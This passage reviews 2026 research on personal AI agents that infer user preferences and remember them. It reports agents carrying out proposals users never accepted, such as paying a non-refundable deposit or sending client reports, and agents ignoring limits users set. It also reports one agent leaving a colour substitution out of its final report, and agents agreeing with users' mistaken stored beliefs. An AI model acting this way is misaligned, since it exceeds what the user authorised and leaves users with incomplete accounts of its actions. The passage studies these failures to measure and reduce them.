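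| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 26.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 91.6 per cent of the required actions, but it made only 69.4 per cent of the user-dependent choices correctly, counting both kinds of detail. It got fewer than half of the tasks entirely right.

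The tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, and the agents sent between 0.08 and 0.35 messages to the user per task. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one message can ask for several details. But even Opus 5, which asked most, requested fewer than half of the details it needed. Between 23 and 40 per cent of the agents' requests were unnecessary, because the information was irrelevant, already in the history, or something they had asked for before. The questions were nearly always clear and answerable, so the agents had trouble deciding when to ask, not how to ask.

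Kimi K3 asked for 16 per cent of the details only the user knew, but got 39 per cent of those details right. The two figures average over the tasks in slightly different ways, but the gap is wide enough to suggest many lucky guesses. The test's designers had tried to prevent such guesses by choosing, where they could, answers that differed from the apps' default settings. The score counts a lucky guess as a success, although the agent had no grounds for it and may guess wrong next time.

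The researchers examined every failed task for two of the agents, Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. At least 84 per cent of the failures involved a wrong choice on the user's behalf. In some cases, the agent didn't notice there was a choice. For example, one agent was asked to book a round trip for a few days and accepted the dates the app had filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed the choice and guessed. When one user wanted a ride with friends, an agent assumed a group of no more than four, which left one of the five people without a seat. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user, then found reasons to guess instead.

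Agents also misread the user's history. When Jordan asked an agent to start recording "my usual morning workout", it found a long record of early runs and started recording a run. But Jordan had since switched to cycling. The log contained five morning rides on the same coastal route between 31 July and 11 August, and no recent morning runs. This mistake does little harm because Jordan would see the wrong activity on the screen. An agent that made the same mistake with a calendar could cancel a meeting because of how the user behaved last year.

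When Jordan's usual choice was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as on the benchmark as a whole. They seem to notice an obstacle on the screen more readily than a gap in what they know. But they didn't always handle the obstacle well. One agent ran ten different searches for a steak that the shop didn't have and stopped only when it reached its step limit. Another couldn't get Jordan's insulated cup in cream, ordered it in pink, and didn't mention the colour in its final report. Failing to report the substitution made the error worse, because Jordan might have cancelled the order in time.

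The researchers then told two agents to list what they couldn't work out and ask about it before starting. Sonnet 5 requested 85 per cent of the necessary details, up from 26, and its success rate rose from 39 to 54 per cent. But it sent 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 26 to 35 per cent, with fewer wasted questions. Neither agent became noticeably better at inferring details from the history, which limited how much asking could help.

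A longer history made the agents ask fewer questions. This spared the user some needless questions, but Qwen3.8-27B also asked for fewer of the details it needed. It asked for 34 per cent of them with no history and 21 per cent with the full record. A record of three thousand past events doesn't show details such as how many friends are coming tonight, but it seems to have made the agent less likely to ask for them.

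Sonnet 5 acted as the user and the judge and was also one of the agents tested, so its mistakes could have affected the scores. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers on 100 runs and found 96 per cent agreement on individual criteria. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed about as often. Human reviewers also found 86 of 89 simulated replies acceptable. These checks support the scoring, but they can't show how the agents would do with people other than Jordan or with a user who answers vaguely.

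### Counting choices outside the language model

A language model can fail to use a record of past choices even when the record is complete. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of learning which tool a user prefers when several would work, such as six apps for ordering coffee. In the first, the language model reads a profile listing how often each tool has succeeded, then chooses one. In the second, a small statistical program chooses the tool, and the language model only identifies the subject of the request and checks whether the user has named a tool.

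The simplest version of the statistical program picks the tool with the highest success rate so far. A more careful version, a *contextual bandit*, also tries tools it knows little about. It gives each tool a score of

$$\hat r + \alpha u,$$

where $\hat r$ is its estimate that the user will accept the tool, $u$ is how uncertain that estimate is, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. As the program gathers data on a tool, $u$ shrinks and the estimate decides.

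Fifty simulated users each made 500 requests across ten subjects, with six tools for each. Each time the assistant picked a tool, it learned whether the choice was correct. Some users always wanted the same tool for a given subject. Others chose each tool with a fixed probability, so no assistant could predict their choices every time. In a tenth of the requests, the user named a tool they didn't usually prefer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on new requests at the end.

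| Who chooses, and from what | Qwen3-30B, fixed favourites | Qwen3-30B, varying choices | GPT-5.2, fixed favourites | GPT-5.2, varying choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no history | 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| Language model, exact success counts | 53.4 | 32.9 | 64.8 | 38.6 |
| Language model, the bandit's probabilities | 34.1 | 26.4 | 53.1 | 35.0 |
| Success counts, with a check for named tools | 82.5 | 41.6 | 86.8 | 43.0 |
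| Bandit, with a check for named tools | 84.3 | 46.2 | 86.9 | 47.3 |

The language models chose badly even when they had the counts. Giving them the bandit's probabilities didn't solve the problem, and both models in the table did worse with the probabilities than with the raw counts. A simple program using the same information chose far better.

Gan and colleagues also prove that, if the statistical program's estimates become accurate enough, combining the program with a language model will eventually bring the error rate closer to a reference assistant's than using the language model alone. But the reference assistant chooses tools in the same proportions as the user, which isn't the best strategy. If a user wants one tool 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, copying those proportions gives the right tool 58 per cent of the time, while always choosing the favourite does so 70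 per cent of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

The researchers repeated the test for the users with varying choices, this time with false or missing feedback. When a fifth of the feedback was false, the bandit's accuracy fell from 45.6 to 37.4 per cent. Losing half of the feedback lowered it only to 42.8 per cent. False feedback does more harm because it makes good and bad tools look more alike, while missing feedback only slows learning. A false-feedback rate of $p$ multiplies the apparent gap between two tools by $1-2p$, so a rate of 20 per cent leaves three fifths of the gap.

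That false feedback was random. Counting more choices would not correct a systematic fault like the missing phone calls in the calendar example.

In another test, every user changed their preferences halfway through. The program that only counted successes ended at 29.6 per cent, down from 42.2 when preferences stayed the same, because it kept relying on old results. The bandit recovered to 41.6 per cent because it went back to trying other tools once the familiar ones began to fail. It can do this because trying the wrong coffee app does little harm, whereas a calendar assistant can't cancel important meetings to learn a user's preferences.

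The advantage disappeared when the request showed what the user wanted. The researchers added descriptions that fitted only one of the six tools but did not name it. When every request for the preferred tool contained such a description, a language model with no history chose correctly 93.4 per cent of the time, the bandit 62.5 per cent, and a language model reading the success counts 74.4 per cent. The counts made the language model less accurate, apparently because it gave too much weight to the user's old habits and too little to the request. An assistant therefore needs a way to tell when a request already makes the user's choice clear, and checking only for named tools would miss requests like these.

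### Users with no history

When a user is new, an assistant has no past choices to learn from. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model's general knowledge to form a prior for the user, then correct it with the user's own choices. They tested this on real people's answers to choice surveys and, in one case, on real trips around London.

Their choice model is the noisy-choice formula, with an option's utility calculated as a weighted sum of its features. For a train journey, the features might be the fare and the travel time. A language model has no sensible way to state a weight directly, because utility has no natural unit. The researchers instead ask it how many francs a particular traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is $V$ and one franc has a weight of $c$, then one extra minute of travel has a weight of

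$$-\frac{cV}{60}.$$

At 30 francs an hour, each extra minute counts against a journey as much as an extra half franc on the fare. These weights become the centre of the prior, and Bayes' rule adjusts them after each choice. Arcanjo and colleagues give the prior a fixed, fairly wide spread so that a few choices can shift the weights.

The table shows the percentage of people's choices that each prior predicted correctly before the assistant had seen any of them. The last column uses both personal details and data on other people who faced the same kind of choice.

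| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and personal details | Other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel between Swiss cities | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
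| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

When the language model was given personal details, its prior beat the uninformed one on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are less impressive than they look because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the Swiss and London journeys.

Adding details such as age, income and household size made predictions of London trips and beer choices much more accurate, but slightly lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets. Most of the benefit came from what the model knew about the choice in general, for instance that travellers dislike paying more to arrive later. That knowledge can give an assistant a reasonable starting point, but is little help in predicting how one traveller differs from the next.

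Arcanjo and colleagues measured the value of the language model's prior by calculating how many people a company would have to survey to predict choices as well. To match its accuracy, the company would need to survey about six people or fewer on every dataset except beer, where it would need about 65. On a stricter measure that also scores the predicted probabilities, it would need between about six and forty. A developer with even a small survey of similar users may therefore not need the language model's guesses. On the London, beer and electric-car data, the language model's prior also stopped giving more accurate predictions than an uninformed prior after a single observed choice by the user.

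Asking the same language model to predict the user's next choice directly from their past choices was never significantly more accurate than updating the prior with Bayes' rule, and was up to 18 points less accurate. This agrees with the results of Gan and colleagues and is based on real people's choices instead of a simulation.

The language model also estimated its own uncertainty poorly. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range around each figure, they had to make the ranges about sixteen times wider before the program learned as fast as it did with their fixed spread. They also asked the same question eight times and used the variation between the answers, but the resulting prior was again too narrow, and the program learned too slowly from real choices. A model can give similar answers each time without knowing the user, so an assistant that used this agreement as its confidence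 would be likely to act when it should ask the user.

### Average accuracy and costly mistakes

Most of these tests report the percentage of correct choices, which gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two calendar assistants each make 100 decisions and get 95 right. The first makes five small errors, each a loss of 1 unit to the user. The second makes four such errors and wrongly cancels a series of meetings, a loss of 100 units. Both score 95 per cent, but the user loses 5 units with the first assistant and 104 with the second.

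An assistant can even score well by never predicting the unusual case. For the user who skips ordinary Mondays but attends the yearly review, an assistant that always predicts absence is right 98 per cent of the time, but its one error each year is on the most important Monday.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the assistant was. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore report *log-loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the option the person chose, averaged over choices. An assistant that gave that option a probability of 50 per cent scores about 0.7, and one that gave it 1 per cent scores about 4.6. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score sharply. For Chinese car buyers, the language model's prior with personal details raised accuracy from 36 to 44 per cent, but its log-loss was 1.15, worse than the uninformed prior's 1.10. Its guesses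 were right more often, but it gave too much probability to the wrong ones. For an assistant that acts once its confidence passes a threshold, this overconfidence could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Rare mistakes are also hard to find in a test of ordinary size. *iPrefBench* has 130 tasks, more than many tests in which an agent has to operate real apps. If an agent completed them all without a disastrous error, its rate of such errors on similar tasks could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, by the rule of three. At that rate, an agent doing ten such tasks a day would make a disastrous error about once every four days.

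## Tests of what agents do with remembered guesses about the user

In the tests described so far, researchers usually gave the agent a record of the user's past choices. An agent with *persistent memory* writes much of that record itself. It stores notes about the user in one session and uses them in later ones, so a guess it writes down in March can determine what it does in June.

### From a conversation to an instruction

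Suppose the calendar assistant sees the four blank reports and tells its user, "You seem to skip the Monday meeting, so from now on I'll cancel it in busy weeks." The user, thinking about something else, neither agrees nor refuses but asks, "Where's the agenda for Thursday?"

After the session, a language model condenses the conversation into notes. One of them reads "Prefers to cancel the Monday meeting in busy weeks." The note leaves out that the assistant suggested this based on four attendance reports, and that the user never responded to the suggestion.

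The note then goes into a store. Many systems convert each note into a *vector*, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar topics get similar vectors. A month later the user writes, "Next week is packed, can you sort out my calendar?" The system converts this request into a vector $q$ as well and compares it with the vector $v$ of every note, using the cosine of the angle between them:

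$$S(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The memory system copies the few highest-scoring notes into the text that the model reads before acting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Similarity* that a high score shows only that a note is on a related topic, not that it is a suitable guide for the task.

The model now receives the request along with the note "Prefers to cancel the Monday meeting in busy weeks" and cancels the meeting. It can't distinguish this note from one the user dictated.

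In one case from the experiments in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the simulated user responded by asking when their passport expired. LangMem, a program that extracts memories from conversations, stored the suggestion as the user's preference and cited a memoir the user had supposedly chosen. When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four language models in the study followed the note without asking the user.

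### Proposals that the user ignored

To find out how often this happens, Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions. In four of them, the user accepts the proposal, changes the subject, accepts with a restriction, or accepts and later revises the arrangement. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The later request is the same in all five. The resulting 800 test instances are spread over 50 simulated histories of 18 sessions each.

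In the invitation scenario, a colleague later invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The agent should accept at once if the user agreed to the arrangement, but check with the user first if the user changed the subject instead. The main score includes only pairs of versions that call for different actions. It is the share of these pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

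The table shows these scores as percentages. All four models are small or fast versions, so larger ones might do better.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Full history | 9 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| A-Mem | 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| MemOS | 9 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| LangMem | 10 | 23 | 6 | 19 |

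An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to carry out the proposal or ask would get 25 per cent of the pairs right. The real agents did worse because they mostly treated the two versions alike.

The same memory systems do well on ordinary memory tests. With Qwen, MemOS scored 75 per cent on questions about facts that had changed, as did LangMem on questions about changing preferences. But those tests seldom measure how an agent uses a memory after retrieving it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four such tests. In 47 to 66 per cent of all cases, the system failed to retrieve the necessary information and answered wrongly. It retrieved the information but still answered wrongly in only 6 to 14 per cent.

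More complete notes can make unauthorised actions more likely. Chen and colleagues added the assistant's proposals to the agents' memories without the users' replies. Qwen with Mem0 then carried out 53 per cent of the proposals that users had ignored, up from 26 per cent. When the researchers also added whether the user had accepted, the figure fell to 29 per cent.

One of these proposals, which the user never accepted, was to book campsites automatically as soon as places became available. The user later asked about a booking that required a non-refundable $95 deposit. With the original MemOS memories, DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen all asked for confirmation. With the proposal added, all three made the booking. When the memory also stated that the user hadn't accepted the proposal, DeepSeek and Qwen asked for confirmation, but Gemini still paid the deposit.

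The agents also took an action more often after the user had ignored their proposal to take it than when they had never proposed it. With the full history available, the difference for Qwen was 44 percentage points.

### Where the user's reply went missing

Chen and colleagues traced each error to a stage of the process. They counted it as a writing error if the stored notes didn't show whether the user had agreed, and as a retrieval error if the notes did show this but the agent didn't receive the relevant ones. In the third group, the agent had the information and still chose wrongly. The table gives each group's percentage of the errors.

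| Memory | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available but not used | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0 | 0 | 71 | 29 |
| Mem0 | 28 | 35 | 20 | 17 |
| A-Mem | 5 | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| MemOS | 12 | 24 | 47 | 17 |
| LangMem | 46 | 0 | 31 | 23 |

In 94 per cent of the pairs, A-Mem's stored notes showed whether the user had agreed, but the five notes it retrieved never did. A reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" doesn't mention invitations, so a search for notes about invitations is unlikely to find it.

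Better retrieval would not have helped the agents that already had the full history. In one scenario, the assistant proposed sending market reports to clients without getting the user's approval, and the user replied by asking about the next basketball game. Later the user mentioned that a report for a client was ready. All four models sent it, even with the whole conversation in context.

Stating the user's answer explicitly helped much more than supplying the conversation. Given only the proposals, Qwen handled 9 per cent of the pairs correctly and DeepSeek 7 per cent. Labelling each proposal as accepted or not raised these scores to 34 and 41 per cent. In a separate comparison, letting DeepSeek reason at length before acting raised its score from 43 to 73 per cent with the labels, but only from 4 to 7 per cent without them, because reasoning can't recover a reply that the memory doesn't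 contain.

The researchers also tested Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal agents that manage their own memories. These agents recorded 86 to 100 per cent of the ignored proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. With Qwen as the underlying model, turning on memory made Hermes carry out ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often, and OpenJarvis 11 points more often. It also reduced needless requests for confirmation, by 24 and 12 points. Users would notice the drop in requests every day, but they might notice that the agent was acting on ignored proposals only when something went wrong.

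OpenJarvis also lost most of the limits users had set, keeping them in only 4 to 11 per cent of the restricted arrangements it stored. Agents sometimes ignored such limits even when they had the full history. One user agreed to have video switched on "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models also arranged a video call with the user's editor.

### Memories that spread to unrelated tasks

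A true note about the user's private life can affect an agent's work on unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), using 105 invented professional tasks in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue and can set the preliminary check to "quick" or "comprehensive". Its notes mention that the user skims novels.

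The notes for each task reflected one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. For comparison, the researchers wrote neutral notes of similar length about everyday life. They then measured the share of important settings that were worse than those the same model chose without notes. Across eight models, 5 to 12 per cent of these settings got worse with neutral notes, and 38 to 83 per cent with notes reflecting a trait.

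These notes described their original context, so the models had enough information to treat a habit of skimming novels as irrelevant to a product catalogue. When memory software instead wrote the notes from simulated conversations, it often left out the context and stored the habit as a general rule. The harmful changes continued, and the models now had less information to help avoid them.

The percentages come from what Dabas and colleagues call a worst-case test, in which a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. To check whether the effect depended on tailored wording, they swapped the notes between tasks, keeping the trait the same but removing any words shared with the new task. The difference between trait notes and neutral notes shrank from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Much of the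 effect on GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have come from notes that echoed the names of the settings.

The researchers also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 with settings that such notes might influence. In simulated tests, they produced a harmful change in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested and 3 of the 50 unflagged ones. One of the flagged tools creates software projects. When the notes described a risk-tolerant user, the agent made a project with regulated health code public instead of private.

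Zhang and colleagues tested another set of models on the same 105 tasks and on 400 cases from an earlier benchmark. In half of the 400 cases, the agent could include private information in an unrelated task, such as a medical condition in a work email. In the other half, the user's stored opinions could lead the agent to agree with the user when it should have been objective. The study compared three memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. The table gives the range of failure rates across six models, in per cent.

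| Failure | Without memory | Three memory systems | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private matters in unrelated tasks | – | 1.5–81.0 | 2.0–79.5 |
| Undue agreement with the user | 2.5–30.5 | 7.5–90.0 | 8.5–88.0 |
| Worse tool settings | 22.9–54.3 | 42.9–97.1 | 37.1–82.9 |

The ranges are wide because the models differ so much. GPT-5.1 let private matters into unrelated tasks in at most 2 per cent of cases, while the much smaller Qwen-3-8B did so in at least 71 per cent. The failure rates for tool settings are high even without memory, probably because a language model judged whether each choice was good enough. The increase with memory is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Dabas and colleagues instead used fixed rules and counted only changes from the choice the model made without notes.

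Stored beliefs can also change an agent's answers to factual questions. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. In their first experiment, they asked models factual questions with and without such a misleading memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56 to 40 per cent, and the share of its answers that followed the user's mistake rose from 24 to 52 per cent.

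The full benchmark, MemSyco-Bench, places these memories in simulated conversations. Its five tasks are answering factual questions, keeping a preference within its original scope, following evidence that contradicts a memory, choosing the current preference over an outdated one, and using a preference where it does apply. Qwen3-8B answered 49 per cent of the factual questions correctly without memory and 31 per cent with the full conversation. The last two tasks matter because an agent could avoid the errors tested by the other three by ignoring its memory, but it would then be useless as a personal assistant.

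Filtering out irrelevant notes is also difficult. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge each note's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones, its rate of degraded settings fell from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above the 7 per cent with neutral notes. A separate model that screened the notes beforehand removed every harmful one, but this was easy because the tasks had nothing to do with the user's private life. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant notes and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. One relevant note was that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for planning meals because it suggests that they are vegetarian.

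### Keeping the evidence with the belief

Agents might avoid some of these errors by storing more than the bare conclusion. Chen and colleagues built an add-on called Grounding Layer, which records what the user has agreed to. After each session, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry lists who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and the passage of conversation that shows this. Before an action with consequences, the agent's own model finds the relevant entry, and fixed rules determine whether the agent may go ahead. If the user hasn't answered a proposal, it stays "pending" and the agent has to ask. A second check searches the original conversation for anything the ledger has missed.

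The researchers tested Grounding Layer with two models and five kinds of memory. In all ten combinations, the agents handled more of the accepted and ignored pairs correctly, up from 6–21 per cent to 36–56 per cent. Unauthorised actions fell from 22–57 per cent of the relevant cases to 8–13 per cent. With Grounding Layer, the proposal to cancel the Monday meeting in the calendar example would have stayed pending, and the assistant would probably have asked the user.

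The add-on needs an extra language model run after every session and more runs before each consequential action, and the agent has to read the whole ledger every time. Chen and colleagues don't report how much delay or expense this adds. If the check before an action breaks down, the action goes ahead, which is the less safe default. The ledger's categories closely match the five versions of each scenario, so the add-on probably does better on this benchmark than it would elsewhere.

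The ledger may not explain all of the improvement. When the agents had the same rules and access to the original conversation but no ledger, DeepSeek with MemOS handled 27 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 44 per cent with the full add-on. For Qwen the figures were 36 and 41 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Grounding Layer records what the user agreed to, but an assistant also needs to know how well founded its beliefs are. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe a memory system that stores each belief with its evidence, its scope and its status. The status shows whether the belief still holds, whether a newer one has replaced it, or whether the user has withdrawn it. In this format, the calendar assistant's guess might read:

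> Does not attend the Monday meeting | evidence: four blank attendance reports | scope: last four Mondays | status: active

The record contains no probability, but a model that reads it can at least detect how little evidence supports the belief. The model could also look up the reports and find that they omit people who phone in.

HabitusMem uses a specially trained language model to write these records. For each new request, the model reads as much of the original history as fits and writes down only the beliefs that matter for that request. It doesn't build on its old summaries, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to later requests. Lu and colleagues report that this takes about 17 seconds per request on one graphics processor.

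The researchers compared HabitusMem with other memory systems on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences and on 771 simulated tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel. The agent attempted each task four times. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and the percentage of tasks completed correctly on all four attempts.

| Memory | Questions, Qwen | Questions, DeepSeek | Tasks, Qwen | Tasks, DeepSeek |
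|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 26.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Mem0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| A-Mem | 48.9 | 40.8 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7 | 48.4 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Full history | 56.9 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 |

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems, and on the tasks it slightly outperformed the full history. In the question test, its notes were about one sixtieth as long as that history. But the agents got only about one task in eight right on all four attempts.

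The extra fields contributed little to this result. Lu and colleagues trained a second version on the same examples to write plain notes, without evidence, scope or status. It was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate on the questions with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek, and it completed more tasks on all four attempts (17 and 14 per cent). Choosing beliefs to suit the request mattered far more. When the writing model couldn't see the request, accuracy on the questions fell to about 40 and 34 per cent.

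Agents can also ignore information in their records. In ten small tests, the user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference. HabitusMem recorded the withdrawal every time, but Qwen complied in only one test and DeepSeek in two. In another ten, a preference applied only when the user was with their partner, and the user was now alone. Qwen handled all ten correctly with the full records and seven with plain notes, while DeepSeek handled only two correctly with the full records. Relying on a label such as "retracted" or "pending" is safer if fixed rules outside the model can block the action, as in Grounding Layer.

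### Constructed and real conversations

Researchers made up the users in these tests, and language models wrote much of what those users said. Replies are especially clear in the benchmark of accepted and ignored proposals, where users either agree explicitly or change the subject completely. To see how people really respond, Chen and colleagues examined about 1,800 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and found 395 proposals by the assistant about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted only 7 per cent of these and accepted another 2 per cent with conditions. They ignored 24 per cent, so the benchmark's central case, an ignored proposal, is fairly common.

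The most common response, at 41 per cent, was to carry on with the proposed activity without saying yes. If an assistant offers to register its user for in-person sessions from now on and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address", the user has probably accepted this registration, but not necessarily a rule for all future ones. In a further experiment with DeepSeek, agents later carried out the arrangement in 31 per cent of cases after a reply like this, the same rate as after an ignored proposal, and in 43 per cent after an explicit yes. The right figure is hard to determine.

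In the clear cases, human reviewers chose the benchmark's official answer 88 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an agent may act if it tells the user what it has assumed. Counting such actions as correct would raise the score of Hermes with Qwen from 21 to 37 per cent.

The failure rates in all these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often a real assistant goes wrong. The evidence on how information gets lost is better, because the researchers ran existing memory software and inspected the notes it wrote. Software that drops the context of a remark in a simulated conversation will probably do the same in a real one. It is less clear how often a real user would leave a risky proposal unanswered. People may read more carefully when an assistant offers to cancel their meetings than when a chatbot offers to rewrite a paragraph.

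## Tests of whether agents ask before acting

An assistant can ask the user when its notes don't show whether they agreed to something. But a language model doesn't follow the expected-value rule for asking unless someone builds it in. Several studies from 2026 tested how often agents ask, whether they ask about the right things, and whether better methods help. The studies used simulated users who always replied.

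### Simulating the reply before asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the rule into REVOIR, a procedure that runs on top of an ordinary language model. In their test on ambiguous questions, the model writes five guesses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then divides each score by the total to get five weights that add up to 1.

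The model then proposes five questions. For each question and each guess about the user's intention, the model writes the reply that a user with that intention would give, revises its guesses and weights to fit the reply, and estimates how good its next action would be. The value of asking is the weighted average of these estimates, minus the burden on the user. In this test, a message is no burden until it exceeds a word limit that the user sets. The burden then grows with length, and at twice the limit it cancels out the benefit of a perfect result. REVOIR asks the best of the five questions only if asking is worth more than acting now.

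For the calendar assistant, "Do you join on Mondays by phone?" would be a good question because yes and no lead to different actions. But if none of the model's five guesses includes the user joining by phone, the question will look like a waste of the user's time. The weights are also a language model's ratings rather than measured frequencies, so they can be overconfident.

The researchers tested REVOIR in ADAPT, a simulated household with more than 230 objects. A user asks for a dish such as an omelette for breakfast and has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of the preferences of users who also appeared in the examples in its instructions, and 56 per cent for new users, which is the fairer figure. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to ask questions in this household satisfied 44 per cent and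 asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 per cent. An agent that always asked did about as well but still asked eleven times as many questions. REVOIR's lead over that agent therefore came from knowing what other users wanted. The test conditions weren't quite the same, because REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could also ask during cooking.

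On ambiguous factual questions, the methods' scores were closer together. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. A second language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, short word limit | 1.9 | 0.54 |
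| REVOIR, long word limit | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary agent, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Agent that has seen the right answer | 0 | 0.62 |

REVOIR's main achievement here was to match the ordinary agent while asking half as many questions. Running the ordinary agent twenty times and combining the results by vote gave slightly better answers than any version of REVOIR, but took more computation.

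The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini could reason before each step. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. This fits the *iPrefBench* results, in which one model often considered asking a question and then found reasons to guess.

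### When a correction can replace a question

In a second version of the factual test, users could reject an answer and explain what they had meant. With the small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total, counting questions and corrections, while every other method needed more. Answering first saves the user a reply when the answer is right, and a wrong answer can still draw out the same information as a question.

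Suppose again that cancelling the Monday series has a 75 per cent chance of being right and is worth 5 units to the user if so, and that asking first reduces the value to the user by 1 unit. Let $c$ be the user's loss if the assistant cancels wrongly and the user has to fix it. Acting first is worth $3.75 - 0.25c$ and asking first is worth 2.75, so acting first is better whenever $c$ is below 4. If the assistant had only drafted a cancellation notice, $c$ might be 0.5, and acting first would be better. For the actual cancellation, $c$ is 100, and asking first is better by 24 units.

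The factual test included no action like cancelling the series. A rejected answer scored zero, so the only harm from a mistake was the effort the user spent correcting it. For actions like the cancellation, developers would have to specify in REVOIR how much harm a mistake does, and the assistant would have to recognise which actions it can't undo.

The user also has to notice the mistake. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its leading guess, so it predicts few corrections when that weight is high. The simulated users never overlooked an answer, but human reviewers agreed with their decisions to accept or reject answers in only 72 of 89 cases.

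### Asking now about a later task

REVOIR concerns questions about the current task. An assistant that works with someone for months could also ask about things that will matter later, when the user may be out of reach. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATRBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents do this.

Each of its 20 invented users has 11 to 19 standing rules that they never volunteer. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events. The agent first helps the user with everyday tasks in a series of sessions, where it may ask about anything. The user then goes offline, and the agent handles new tasks alone, such as replying to an invitation to a crowded event. Each of these 284 final tasks depends on one rule, and the agent passes only if its first relevant decision follows that rule.

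The table gives the range across eight models, in per cent.

| What the agent received | Final tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 15.0–23.7 |
| Advice that it may ask about standing rules | 13.3–32.0 |
| An order to ask about one in every session | 18.2–32.1 |
| The relevant rule itself | 82.5–96.7 |

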